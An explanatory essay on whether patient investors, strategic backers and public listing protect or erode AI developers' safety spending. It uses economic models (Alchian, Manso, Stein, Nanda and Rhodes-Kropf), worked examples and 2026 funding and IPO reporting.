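# Investor patience, strategic backers and funding cycles as protection for AI safety spending

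## How competition can select against safety spending, and what outside money changes

AI developers, the companies that train large AI models and sell access to them, spend part of their budget on safety. This covers testing models for dangerous abilities before release, research on keeping models under human control, and staff who watch for misuse. Customers pay for some of this through the price of the product. At a developer that runs at a loss, investors pay for the rest.

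The worry about that arrangement is much older than AI. A firm that bears a cost its rivals avoid must charge more or earn less, and a firm that earns too little for too long closes, even if it had good reasons for bearing the cost. Economists call this process selection, by analogy with biology. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Alchian (1950) gave the argument a form that is still useful.

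### Survival without motives

Alchian challenged the textbook assumption that firms maximize profit. He argued that no manager can do this under uncertainty, because each available action has a range of possible outcomes and the ranges overlap. But economists can still predict a good deal without the assumption, because the market selects firms by their actual profits. In Alchian's words, "those who realize positive profits are the survivors", and those who make losses disappear. This holds whether the profits came from foresight, imitation or luck.

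To show how little outcomes depend on motive, Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be in a few hours, even though no traveler planned their route. If the stations were on another road, the traffic would be there instead, even if every traveler made the same choice.

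The same paper gives a more realistic example, in which wages rise and every businessman truthfully says his workforce will stay the same. Firms that happen to use less labor now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labor. Similarly, the AI industry's average level of safety work could fall even if no developer cut its own, because customers had moved to developers that did less of it to begin with.

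Competition selects against safety spending less strictly than the argument first suggests, for two reasons. A firm needs only positive profit to survive, not maximum profit, so one with a comfortable margin can waste some of it or spend it on safety. Survival also depends on a firm's position relative to its actual competitors. Alchian compared business to a race that somebody wins "even if all the competitors loaf". If every developer bore the same safety cost, none would fall behind because of it.

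Chance can also strongly affect which AI developers survive, because selection works on a large and varied population over many trials, and only a handful of companies train the most capable models. In an illustration Alchian borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players draw level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. The survival or failure of one safety-minded developer would therefore prove little about whether safety is profitable.

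Imitation can select against safety spending faster than bankruptcy can. When firms cannot tell why their rivals succeeded, they copy what the successful ones have in common, which is how Alchian explained customary markups and "proper" advertising budgets. If the leading developer tests its models lightly, others may treat light testing as normal. Imitation could also spread careful testing if the leader tested carefully.

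### The parts of the safety cost

The safety cost is what a developer gives up for safety, and only part of it appears in the accounts as spending. Two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, sell similar models at the same price. Each has yearly sales of $100 million and costs of $95 million, leaving a profit of $5 million. Alder then decides to be more careful than Birch.

Alder hires a testing team and reserves some of its computers for the team's experiments, at $6 million a year. This spending on staff and computing is the visible part of the cost. Alder also holds back its new model for two months while the team looks into a worrying test result, and loses $5 million of sales to Birch. It then turns down a customer who wants the model for a kind of surveillance that Alder thinks is dangerous. Birch accepts the contract, which is worth $4 million a year. For simplicity, this example assumes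 that gaining or losing these sales leaves other costs unchanged. Alder now sells $91 million and spends $101 million, a loss of $10 million, while Birch makes a profit of $14 million.

Forgone income makes up $9 million of Alder's $15 million safety cost. An outsider who compared the two firms' safety budgets would miss it.

Alder could probably charge more for some of its safety work. A business that lets a model handle its files will pay for a model that does not delete them. But much of the harm that safety work prevents would fall on people who are not customers, such as the victims of a fraud that somebody else commits with the model's help, so a buyer gains little personally from preventing it. Even a buyer who cares has trouble telling a well-tested model from a poorly tested one, because Alder and Birch can both advertise their care, the two models behave alike on an ordinary day,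 and the accidents in question may be rare or may never have happened yet.

### Slack, and who supplies it

Alder needs slack, meaning resources beyond those a firm requires to keep operating. A firm can build slack from past profits or the earnings of another line of business, or get it from outside. If Alder had started with a profit of $20 million instead of $5 million, it could have paid the whole safety cost and still finished $5 million ahead. Slack that pays for safety is a buffer, but managers don't have to use it that way and could spend the same money on more computers or a price cut.

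In the Chicago example, an investor who funds a loss-making firm is like someone driving a fuel truck down a road without stations. Travelers on that road can keep going for as long as the truck keeps coming. Selection continues, but the firm's survival now depends on pleasing its investors as well as its customers, and investors differ a good deal in what they want and how long they can wait.

Venture funds collect money from pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families, buy shares in young companies, and typically promise to return the money within about ten years. Most of their companies disappoint, so they look for the few that might grow enormously, and they profit when one is sold or lists on a stock exchange. Sovereign funds invest on behalf of a state and usually have no deadline for returning the money, though that state may want something besides profit, such as data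 centers at home.

Strategic backers are investors that are also suppliers, customers or rivals of the firm they fund. A cloud company that invests in Alder may care less about Alder's profits than about the computing Alder will rent from it. Such a backer also answers to its own owners. Fortune (2026) reported that the carmaker Tesla put $2 billion into a $20 billion funding round for xAI, the AI developer founded by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. In return Tesla got preferred stock, whose holders are generally paid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or wound up. Tesla's shareholders had not expected the investment, and they became part-owners of a SpaceX subsidiary when xAI merged into SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

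Unlike all of these, a lender receives interest and repayment on fixed dates and gains nothing extra if the borrower grows a hundredfold, so it wants the borrower never to miss a payment. Public shareholders, who buy on a stock exchange, range from pension funds to individuals trading on their phones. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that Anthropic had set aside up to 20% of the shares in its November 2026 sale for individual investors.

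### How a funding round works

A private company usually raises money in rounds, by selling new shares to investors at an agreed price. Say Alder has 100 shares, of which its founders and staff hold 80 and an early investor holds 20. A venture fund agrees to invest $20 million at $800,000 a share, so Alder issues 25 new shares. The money is enough to cover two years of losses at the present rate.

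At that price of $800,000 a share, the 100 old shares are worth $80 million (the "pre-money" valuation), and the company with the new cash is worth $100 million ("post-money"). The fund owns 25 of the 125 shares, or 20%. The founders still have their 80 shares, but these are now 64% of the total, a reduction called dilution. In general, an investor who puts in an amount *I* at a pre-money valuation *V* owns *I*/(*V* + *I*) of the company, and each earlier owner's percentage is multiplied by *V*/(*V* + *I*).

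If investors think less of Alder, the same $20 million costs its owners far more:

| | Before the round | $20m at a pre-money valuation of $80m | $20m at a pre-money valuation of $30m |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares issued | none | 25 | about 67 |
| Founders and staff | 80% | 64% | 48% |
| Early investor | 20% | 16% | 12% |
| New investor | none | 20% | 40% |

The founders lose their majority immediately on the worse terms, but only in the third such round on the better terms, as their holding falls from 64% to 51% to 41%. This assumes one vote per share, and many technology companies issue classes of shares with unequal votes so that founders can keep control. A founder who wants to protect a safety budget therefore has a reason beyond personal wealth to care about the valuation.

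The arithmetic looks different for the largest developers. Figures in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) imply that the new investors received less than 0.9% of OpenAI. That $11 billion would cover Alder's losses for 1,100 years. As long as a developer's valuation stays that high, its existing owners give up very little of the company to fund even a large safety cost.

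A valuation is only the price of the newest shares, which a few parties negotiate, multiplied by the number of all shares. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that in September investors had offered to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. The $300 billion gap suggests that such figures have only a loose basis.

### What listing changes

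A listing, usually through an initial public offering (IPO), lets the general public buy a company's shares and trade them on an exchange. It can raise a lot of money at once. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported that Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each, which comes to $81.3 billion. Judging by the market value at the end of the day of the IPO, the offering was only about a twentieth of the company.

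In exchange, the company must publish its results on a schedule, which for listed companies in the United States is every quarter. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has proposed letting them report every six months instead. Almazora (2026) reported in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* that groups representing financial advisers and analysts objected that investors would know less and pay more for information. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) was also critical, and in late November it still described the change as a proposal.

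Analysts at banks and research firms forecast each quarter's figures, and the press reports the result as a hit or a miss. For SpaceX's third quarter of 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) compared revenue of $14.6 billion with the $12.86 billion that analysts expected, and operating income of $2.79 billion with the expected $2.33 billion. The satellite internet service Starlink gained 1.6 million consumer subscribers, short of the 2.29 million forecast.

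While Alder is private, it can show the worrying test result to a handful of investors in confidence and explain why its two-month delay will push back sales. Once listed, it reports a quarter in which sales fell short of the forecast, and it is not allowed to give favored shareholders a fuller explanation than it gives everyone else.

Those shareholders can also sell the same day they lose faith, while investors in a private company often have to wait years for a chance to sell. Anthropic's shares touched $114.99 on their first day and stood at around $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), a swing of more than $350 billion in the company's market value within hours. The swing did not change how much cash Anthropic had, since in ordinary trading one investor sells to another. A falling price affects a company indirectly,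 because new shares raise less, staff whose pay includes shares feel poorer, and a bidder may find the company cheap enough to buy. Some insiders cannot sell immediately. Gerut noted that an agreement bars Musk from selling any SpaceX shares until 2027.

### Who owns the developers

As of early December 2026, most of the leading American developers have public shareholders, either directly or through a parent company. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, which is listed, as is Meta. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). SpaceX then raised $75 billion in its IPO in June (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*). Anthropic, a public benefit corporation (a company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public benefit alongside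 shareholders' interests), filed for its IPO on October 26 and began trading on November 19 (Anthropic, 2026). ABC News called it the first major AI lab to go public, which is accurate if SpaceX is counted as a rocket company. OpenAI is still private, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out an IPO in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) put the expected date in the first half of 2027.

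### Three positions

People who accept everything above still disagree about how outside money affects safety. Some think patient investors are a buffer because, until the cash runs out, they let developers bear costs that customers will not pay. Others think the pressure comes from the investors themselves, because people who invest sums this large expect growth that leaves little room for delays or for turning down business. A third group argues that stock markets can be as patient as private investors, since shareholders will pay today for profits they expect many years from now, so going public need not shorten a developer's planning horizon.

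The disagreement is about a few questions. Do firms with spare money spend it on safety, or on more of what they already do? How long can the largest developers continue without new funding, and what have their strategic backers and lenders obtained in return for the money so far? Do listed firms plan less far ahead than private ones, and do their managers cut safety spending to meet a quarterly forecast? If managers are tempted to, can a company's charter or a founder's votes stop them?

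## The case that patient investors buy time for safety, and that the time runs out

The careful version of the argument that patient money protects safety spending treats that protection as temporary. On this view, investors give developers a few years in which they can spend more on safety than customers will pay for, after which competition again favors developers that spend less on it. The idea of a temporary reprieve comes from two essays on much larger subjects.

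The economist Robin Hanson argued in *This is the Dream Time* that our era is a short exception to life near subsistence. Our distant ancestors lived that way, and Hanson expects our distant descendants to do so too, because some groups will always have more children than others and population will eventually catch up with income. Doubling income once a century for a million years would multiply it by 10<sup>3000</sup>, far more than the 10<sup>70</sup> atoms Hanson estimated are available in the galaxy. In the meantime, rich people have "larger buffers of wealth to cushion our mistakes" and can live long and happily while acting on crazy beliefs.

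Hanson's essay presents this buffer as one of the causes of delusion, not as something to praise. The buffer protects foolish spending as well as wise spending.

Scott Alexander took up Hanson's phrase in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay about competitions in which anyone who refuses to sacrifice some value for an advantage loses to somebody who will. Alexander says excess resources are one of the things that hold such competitions back. For example, the first animals to find a dead whale on the seabed have more food than they can eat, and they live easily until others arrive and the fastest breeders multiply. A reply to the essay, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, objects that this pessimism depends on people being completely selfish, and that the outlook improves a lot if they are only 95% selfish. Slightly generous managers would help less than this suggests, because Alchian's argument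 works whatever managers want. Slightly generous customers or investors would help more, because they can pay the safety cost.

In *Dreamtime Drift*, written almost fifteen years after the original essay, Hanson admitted he had thought too little about how hard and painful a return of selection might be. Losing easy money could likewise be worse for a developer than never having had it, if the developer had by then hired people and made promises that only that money could support.

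### Why a funder might tolerate failure

Investors choose to be patient, and Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, worked out when a funder gains by tolerating failure. In his model, a funder hires a worker for two periods. In each period, the worker can use a familiar method, try a new one with an unknown chance of success, or do nothing. The funder sees only whether the work succeeded.

Suppose the familiar method works half the time. The new one has a 45% chance of working at first, but if it works once, its estimated chance rises to 72%. Over two periods, the familiar method produces one success on average. A worker who tries the new method, keeps it if it works and otherwise returns to the familiar one produces an average of 0.45 + (0.45 × 0.72) + (0.55 × 0.5), or about 1.05 successes. This worker is more likely to fail in the first period than a colleague using the familiar method,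 and gains the advantage only in the second. A funder who judged them after one period would therefore tend to keep the wrong one.

The best contract for exploration therefore pays no bonus for an early success, because the familiar method produces early successes more often, but pays well for two successes in a row. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may even reward an early failure as evidence that the worker tried it. A worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

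Manso also proved that a series of short contracts cannot do this as effectively. If the funder pays for success in the first period, the worker is tempted to use the familiar method. If the funder pays for failure, the worker does nothing, because doing nothing is more likely to fail than trying the new method. When the new method takes sufficiently more effort than the old one, no series of short contracts produces any exploration. The threat of dismissal discourages idleness, but it can also drive a worker back to the familiar method.

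Some evidence from outside the model supports this. Manso cites a 2010 study by Tian and Wang, which found that companies were significantly more innovative when their venture capitalists tolerated failure. But tolerating failure may not always be enough. *Motivating Innovation with Misspecified Contracts* (Mudekereza, 2026) describes a "breakthrough trap", in which an early success that nobody can explain makes the worker doubt the funder's entire view of the odds, until no contract can keep the worker exploring.

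Much safety research resembles the new method in Manso's model. A team that wants to detect deception from a model's internal workings might have nothing usable for years, and an investor who wanted results every year would probably steer it toward something easier. But the funder in Manso's model collects the gains when the work succeeds, so the result supports patience with research that may one day make a better product. It gives an investor no reason to pay for precautions that benefit only strangers and will never earn the company anything, such as Alder's refusal of the surveillance contract.

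### How much time the money buys

A developer's runway is its cash divided by its yearly cash burn, or *T* = *C*/*B*. A hypothetical developer that has $100 billion in cash and burns $40 billion a year has a runway of two and a half years.

Suppose it spends $2 billion a year on safety and cuts all of it. Its annual burn falls to $38 billion and its runway grows by about seven weeks, to 100/38, or 2.63 years. Suppose instead that it keeps the safety budget but delays one new model, losing $5 billion of income without reducing its spending. It then has $95 billion, which lasts 2.375 years, so the delay shortens the runway by about six and a half weeks, almost as much as cutting the safety budget would add.

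A delay becomes relatively more expensive as the cash runs down:

| | With $100bn in cash | With $20bn in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Runway at $40bn a year | 2.5 years | 6 months |
| Time gained by abolishing a $2bn yearly safety budget | about 7 weeks | about 10 days |
| Time lost to one delay that forgoes $5bn | about 6.5 weeks | about 6.5 weeks |

Cutting the safety budget saves money only for as long as the runway lasts, so a cut made near the end saves little. Delaying a release to finish safety testing costs $5 billion whenever it happens. An executive with six months of cash would gain ten days of runway by dismissing the safety staff and more than six weeks by releasing the model before they had finished testing it. So if the buffer fails, the company may cut testing short well before it cuts the safety budget.

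The example probably overstates the cost of some delays. Customers who wait for the new model instead of going to a rival still pay eventually, and a model that nobody is using yet needs fewer computers to run. The example also makes the developer look more financially secure than it is, because no company can wait until its money runs out to raise more.

### Investors who wait for other investors

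A short runway endangers a developer only if investors might refuse to extend it. They may refuse because of bad news about the developer, but *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) showed that they can also refuse when nothing about the developer has changed. Venture capitalists call this possibility financing risk. The paper quotes an October 2008 email in which Douglas Leone, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, told a colleague that any company with less than a year of cash was in trouble.

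In their model a young company needs $100 million to attempt something difficult. A year later there is a 50% chance that a larger company buys it, a 20% chance that it has failed, and a 30% chance that the result is unclear and it needs another $100 million to try again. A buyer pays $300 million if the company could easily raise money elsewhere. If it could not, it has to take what the buyer offers, which is $100 million. Good and bad funding markets each have an 80% chance of lasting another year, and investors want a return of 10%. (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf drew their charts with these numbers, though without the dollar signs.)

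By their formula, funding this company is worth $23 million more than it costs in a good market and $35 million less than it costs in a bad one, although its technology is equally promising in both. If investors could rely on each other to invest in every market, funding it would always be worth $50 million more than it costs.

In a bad market, each of these investors correctly expects the others to stay away, and their absence lowers the sale price enough to make staying away the rational decision. The argument depends on this fall in price. If a shortage of later investors only took away some later profits, investing today could still be profitable, so somebody would invest and the forecast that nobody would do so would be wrong. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf mention that nervous employees or hesitant customers could lower the company's value in the same way. An AI developer is exposed to both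 risks, because its researchers can easily find other jobs and its business customers do not want to build on a model whose maker might disappear.

A richer backer does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose an investor has $200 million set aside for the company, enough for two attempts. If the market turns bad after the first attempt, putting in the second $100 million is a losing investment for this investor too, so they won't do it. The investor can foresee this and is therefore no more willing to fund the first attempt than anyone else. In the model, a backer escapes the problem only by being rich enough never to need another investor. That takes capital of *x*/*r*, where *x* is the money needed each period and *r* is the required return. At a 10% return, a company that needs $5 million a year would need a backer with $50 million. For the developer that burns $40 billion a year, it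 would be $400 billion. These figures assume the need could continue forever, so a developer approaching profitability could manage with less.

In theory, a binding promise works better. If an investor guarantees the second $100 million but gets it back should the project fail, funding the company in a good market is worth about $40 million more than it costs, up from $23 million without the promise. In practice, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue, contracts can rarely distinguish a failed project from a market where investors are frightened. The founders would then spend the guaranteed money even if the project failed, and the gain drops to $21 million, slightly less than with no promise. Such a promise costs more when a project is more likely to fail, so the most experimental companies get the least protection. A developer that plans years of uncertain research before it sells anything is in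 a much weaker position than one with a popular chatbot.

The model also includes companies so promising that investors fund them in any market, and the largest AI developers may be among them. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf predict that when money is tight, fewer companies will get funding, but those that do will raise more relative to their spending, because investors want them to go longer before they have to raise again. In that case, a downturn would give the strongest developers longer runways while the others closed.

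### Rivals who know that the funder might leave

The economists Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein (1990) described how a funder's precautions can make a company vulnerable to its rivals. A funder often cannot check how much a company earned, so the founders could keep the profits and report a bad year. To prevent this, the funder makes further money depend on good results. This keeps the founders honest, but it also means a rival can drive them out by causing a bad year, because the funding then stops.

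Suppose Birch has plenty of cash and Alder depends on a venture fund. By cutting its prices, Birch can raise the chance that Alder has a bad year from 30% to 70%. The fund has a 90% chance of renewing its support after a good year and a 40% chance after a bad one. If Alder closed, Birch would earn an extra $60 million. The price cut is therefore worth (0.7 − 0.3) × (0.9 − 0.4) × $60 million, or $12 million, to Birch, so Birch will cut its prices if doing so costs less than that.

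If the fund were more forgiving and had an 80% chance of renewing after a bad year, the same price cut would be worth only $2.4 million. Tolerance of failure, which encourages exploration in Manso's model, therefore also protects a company from its rivals. But founders who expect forgiveness have less reason to report honestly.

A pause for safety makes Alder more vulnerable. Sales fall during the pause, and a funder who cannot judge the test results sees only a bad year. Birch could time its price cut for that moment. If Birch released a good new product during the pause, it would have the same effect on Alder's funder, even if Birch intended no harm.

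### Shareholders who are not fooled

Going public makes a company less dependent on a single funder, but it brings in shareholders who know the company mainly through its published figures. In a model by the economist Jeremy Stein (1989), managers sacrifice the future to improve those figures even though shareholders are perfectly rational and understand what the managers are doing. A simplified version of the model shows why.

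Let *e* be the profit that Alder would report this year if its manager did nothing to improve it. The manager can add an amount *b* by putting off something useful, such as safety tests. This does lasting damage *L*(*b*) to the company, and each extra dollar does more damage than the last. Shareholders see only the total, *e* + *b*. They guess that the manager has added some amount *g*, subtract it, and value the company at *m* times what remains. If the manager gives today's share price a weight of *s*, the manager chooses *b* to maximize

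*s* × *m* × (*e* + *b* − *g*) − *L*(*b*).

The manager cannot change the guess *g*, so it does not affect the choice of *b*. The manager gains by increasing *b* until the damage from one more dollar equals the benefit through the share price, which happens when *L*′(*b*) = *s* × *m*.

For example, suppose shareholders value Alder at 20 times its profit, the manager puts a weight of 0.05 on the share price, and adding *b* million dollars to reported profit does the company *b*²/20 million dollars of damage. The manager then adds $10 million, which does $5 million of damage. Shareholders expect this and subtract $10 million, so they value the company correctly and nobody gains from the damage.

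Even if Alder carried out all of its tests and honestly reported *e*, shareholders would still subtract $10 million and undervalue the company by $200 million. A way to prove that Alder had put nothing off, such as an outside inspection of its testing, would help. A manager who did not care about today's share price would not put off any tests, because *s* would be zero.

### Who holds this view

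Some developers have built their plans on patient investors. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever started with two partners in 2024, intended to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. The three wrote in their founding statement that this business model insulated their work on safety from short-term commercial pressure. It also made them completely dependent on investors, since they had no customers to help cover the company's costs.

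Anthropic chose to sell products and then to list its shares, and its critics think the listing will weaken its commitment to safety. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School said of decisions that favor safety over profit that "the stock price will react", which would give investors a reason to press the company. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, was more concerned about competitors. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story from the week before the listing, Kreps asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI would rethink their guardrails when competing with Chinese models that answer almost anything. Kreps thinks the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

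The law professor Ann Lipton told The Verge that, whatever the people in charge want to do for society, the "real constraint" on them is "the fact that Anthropic needs money". *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) quoted the remark as a warning about the listing, but it applied equally when Anthropic was private.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the criticism on the day of the listing. He promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems are safe, and said a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", NPR reported. Anthropic's financial position did improve, since it raised a further $26 billion in a private placement alongside the IPO, according to NPR.

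But the critics worry about the share price, which affects the people making the decisions. NPR put the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion. If a delayed model lowered the price by 5%, those holdings would lose $11.6 billion on paper. In Stein's terms, the listing gave Anthropic more cash and may also have increased *s*. All of these statements date from within about a week of the listing, so neither side could yet point to a decision that settled the matter.

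### What the case assumes

The buffer protects safety spending only if managers want to spend their slack on safety and investors let them. It runs out only if the outside money stops before the developer can support itself. A comfortably profitable developer could keep paying for safety from its own profits for as long as they lasted, whatever the funding market did.

The models of how the buffer ends also depend on certain conditions. Financing risk threatens only developers whose value depends on market sentiment. A rival gains by draining a competitor's cash only if the competitor's funders are quick to leave. Stein's model applies only if managers care about the current share price and shareholders cannot see what the managers have put off.

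The last assumption is that the extra years are worth having. A developer that is careful for three years and then skips the same safety work as everyone else has only postponed the harm. The time is worth more if, for example, researchers use it to make safety methods so cheap that customers cover the cost, or governments use it to require the same tests of every developer, so that none falls behind by running them.

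## The case that investors and abundant money are themselves the pressure

Patient money protects safety only if investors will wait for safety work as well as for profit. Some writers on AI governance think investors are a main reason developers hurry. In *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), Hermle examined developers' corporate structures, internal safety rules and policy work, and argued that "strong profitability incentives increasingly force these efforts into ineffectiveness". A developer of leading models needs enormous sums, and its investors could fund a less cautious company instead. On this view, even a safety-minded developer has to behave as if profit came first.

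Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, describe a related conflict at OpenAI and Anthropic, which each raise billions from people who want a profit, then let self-appointed guardians decide how much of that profit to give up. They call the tension "deep and potentially unmanageable".

### Investors select too

Investors may be harder to please than customers. In Alchian's account, a firm survives if it makes any profit, but an investor with money for only one company wants the one most likely to win.

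Suppose investors expect the leading developer to end up worth $100 billion and the runner-up $20 billion. If Alder and Birch are equally likely to lead, each is worth $60 billion. If Alder's two-month delay lowers its chance of leading by one percentage point, investors should value the company at $800 million less, even though the delay cost it only $5 million in sales.

These invented figures value Alder at 600 times its yearly sales, which is high but has precedent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) put xAI's valuation at about 800 times its last annual revenue and OpenAI's at about 75 times. At such prices, nearly all of a company's value depends on how it might grow.

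*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much of the hurry comes from a prize of this kind. In its model, three companies race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they all followed a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%.

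The gap in risk arises because the companies compete for a commercial prize and because each bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. If Gan removes the competition first, over 90% of the gap closes, but the share depends on the order of removal and averages 65% over both orders. That average falls to 44% if the racing companies run a 25% risk instead of 75%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario, then set the competition in the model strong enough to produce the assumed speed. The result is an estimate of how much the prize would have to matter to explain such a race, not a measurement of a real one. The model also contains no investors, and a founder rich enough to need none would compete for the same prize. An investor with equal stakes in all three companies would prefer the slow pace, since one of them wins the prize either way. So the critics' argument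 fits investors who have bet on a single developer better than those with stakes in all of them.

Investors also differ on which strategy they think will win. Those who funded Safe Superintelligence accepted its plan to put off all sales. Investors will apparently fund caution if they expect it to put the company ahead eventually, though agreeing to caution in advance is easier than accepting a particular delay while a rival pulls ahead.

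### Patience without concern for outsiders

An investor willing to wait decades can still want an unsafe release. Suppose that releasing a model now has a 99% chance of being worth 100 to a company's owners and a 1% chance of causing harm of 10,000 to other people. The harm would bankrupt the company, but the owners would lose only their stake. Waiting until the model is safe is worth a certain 95 to the owners, because some customers will have gone to a rival.

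| | Value to the owners | Value to society, owners included |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.99 × 100 = 99 | 99 − (0.01 × 10,000) = −1 |
| Wait | 95 | 95 |

The owners release the model, as they would whenever the chance of disaster is smaller than the share of their value they would lose by waiting (5% here). The size of the harm doesn't affect their choice, so they would choose the same if it were a million. Waiting is better for society once the chance of disaster exceeds about 1 in 2,000.

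A longer horizon does not change the owners' choice. If they count ten times as much future profit, releasing is worth 990 and waiting is worth 950, so they still release. Patience would help if waiting only delayed the same money, because perfectly patient owners would then value waiting at the full 100. But patience does not bring back customers who have left for good. The companies in Gan's model are already patient, discounting future gains by only 0.25% a month, and they still race.

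Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets building a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility can never lose more than it has. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, noted that the conventional defense of limited liability is that companies need it to raise capital efficiently. If so, the rule that helps companies raise money also reduces what investors stand to lose when those companies put other people at risk.

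But in Shavell's model, outside money can also be protective. When the law holds a company liable for all the harm it causes, the company takes more care the more assets it has to lose. If the owners in the example had more than 400 of other assets at risk, they would wait. Money a developer has raised but not spent could make it more careful in the same way.

Trout asked which developers could survive a $20 billion bill for damages, roughly as much as insurers could feasibly cover. On mid-2025 finances, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while many start-ups plausibly could not. Anthropic has since raised more than five times that amount in its share sale and the private placement alongside it. But Trout suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident, and thinks the race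 for market share distorts their decisions at least as much as a limited ability to pay does.

Some disasters would ruin every developer, which gives even selfish owners a reason to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, knowing that a disaster would permanently end both their profits. When neither firm is ahead, both pause if their technology is only a little beyond what is safe, but they race if it is far beyond. Here a long horizon does make owners more willing to pause, provided that they expect large profits later and would lose little by pausing, but it doesn't make them consider anyone else's losses.

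A rival's behavior can remove this motive. If Birch takes the risk anyway, Alder's owners face ruin whether or not Alder joins in. Wioletta Dziuda, an economist at the University of Chicago, said in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise concludes that fear of coming second leads developers to undervalue the option to wait.

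### Cheap money for careless developers

When money is cheap, Birch can raise it as easily as Alder, which removes some of the discipline that customers impose. Suppose Birch's model deletes the files of several large customers, and Birch loses a third of its sales when they leave. Without a backer, Birch might close, and other developers would learn to test for that fault. If an investor covers the loss, Birch carries on. Trout argues that markets punish accidents that hurt a company's own customers much better than accidents that hurt strangers, so a generous investor weakens discipline in the cases where it worked best.

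A backer could try to fund only careful developers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models the effect of making computing cheaper for one competitor. Each developer in the model buys computing and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster. A developer counts as safety-conscious if it believes that safety is expensive to achieve.

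In the simulations, helping a developer that was much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually made the world safer, but helping one that was only somewhat more safety-conscious often made the world less safe. Enough help could leave a single developer's rivals practically unable to compete, which let it concentrate on safety, and the chance of disaster approached zero. But where performance made safety considerably harder, smaller amounts of help increased the danger.

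This result is a problem for defenders of patient money, because a backer has to find a developer far more careful than the others, and perhaps fund it lavishly. Backing a slightly better company may only make the race closer.

### The rising price of staying in the race

In the same model, a developer's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers. If two equal developers both raise money for ten times as much computing, each still has a 50% chance. If one of them turns the money down, its chance drops to 24%, assuming that performance grows with the square root of computing. So the more money investors offer, the more every developer needs to raise to keep up, including one that would have preferred a smaller and slower industry.

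More computing for everyone can also pay for more safety work, and whether it keeps up depends on how quickly safety becomes harder as models improve. Jensen and colleagues write a developer's odds of causing no disaster as

*s* = *A* × *X*<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> ÷ *p*<sup>θ</sup>,

where *X*<sub>s</sub> is the computing it spends on safety, *p* is the performance of its model, and *A* is a constant. The exponent α describes how well safety work scales, and θ how much harder better performance makes it. Performance grows with the computing spent on it, raised to a power β. Doubling both kinds of computing therefore multiplies the odds by 2<sup>α − θβ</sup>.

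If a developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and α and β are both 0.5, doubling its computing raises that chance to nearly 12% when θ is 1.5 but lowers it to about 8.5% when θ is 0.5. When identical developers choose their own spending, cheaper computing makes disaster more likely exactly when θ is greater than α/β. Nobody knows the real value of θ, and it probably differs between kinds of danger. A fixed team of testers becomes a smaller burden as a company grows, but keeping control of a much more capable model may take far more work.

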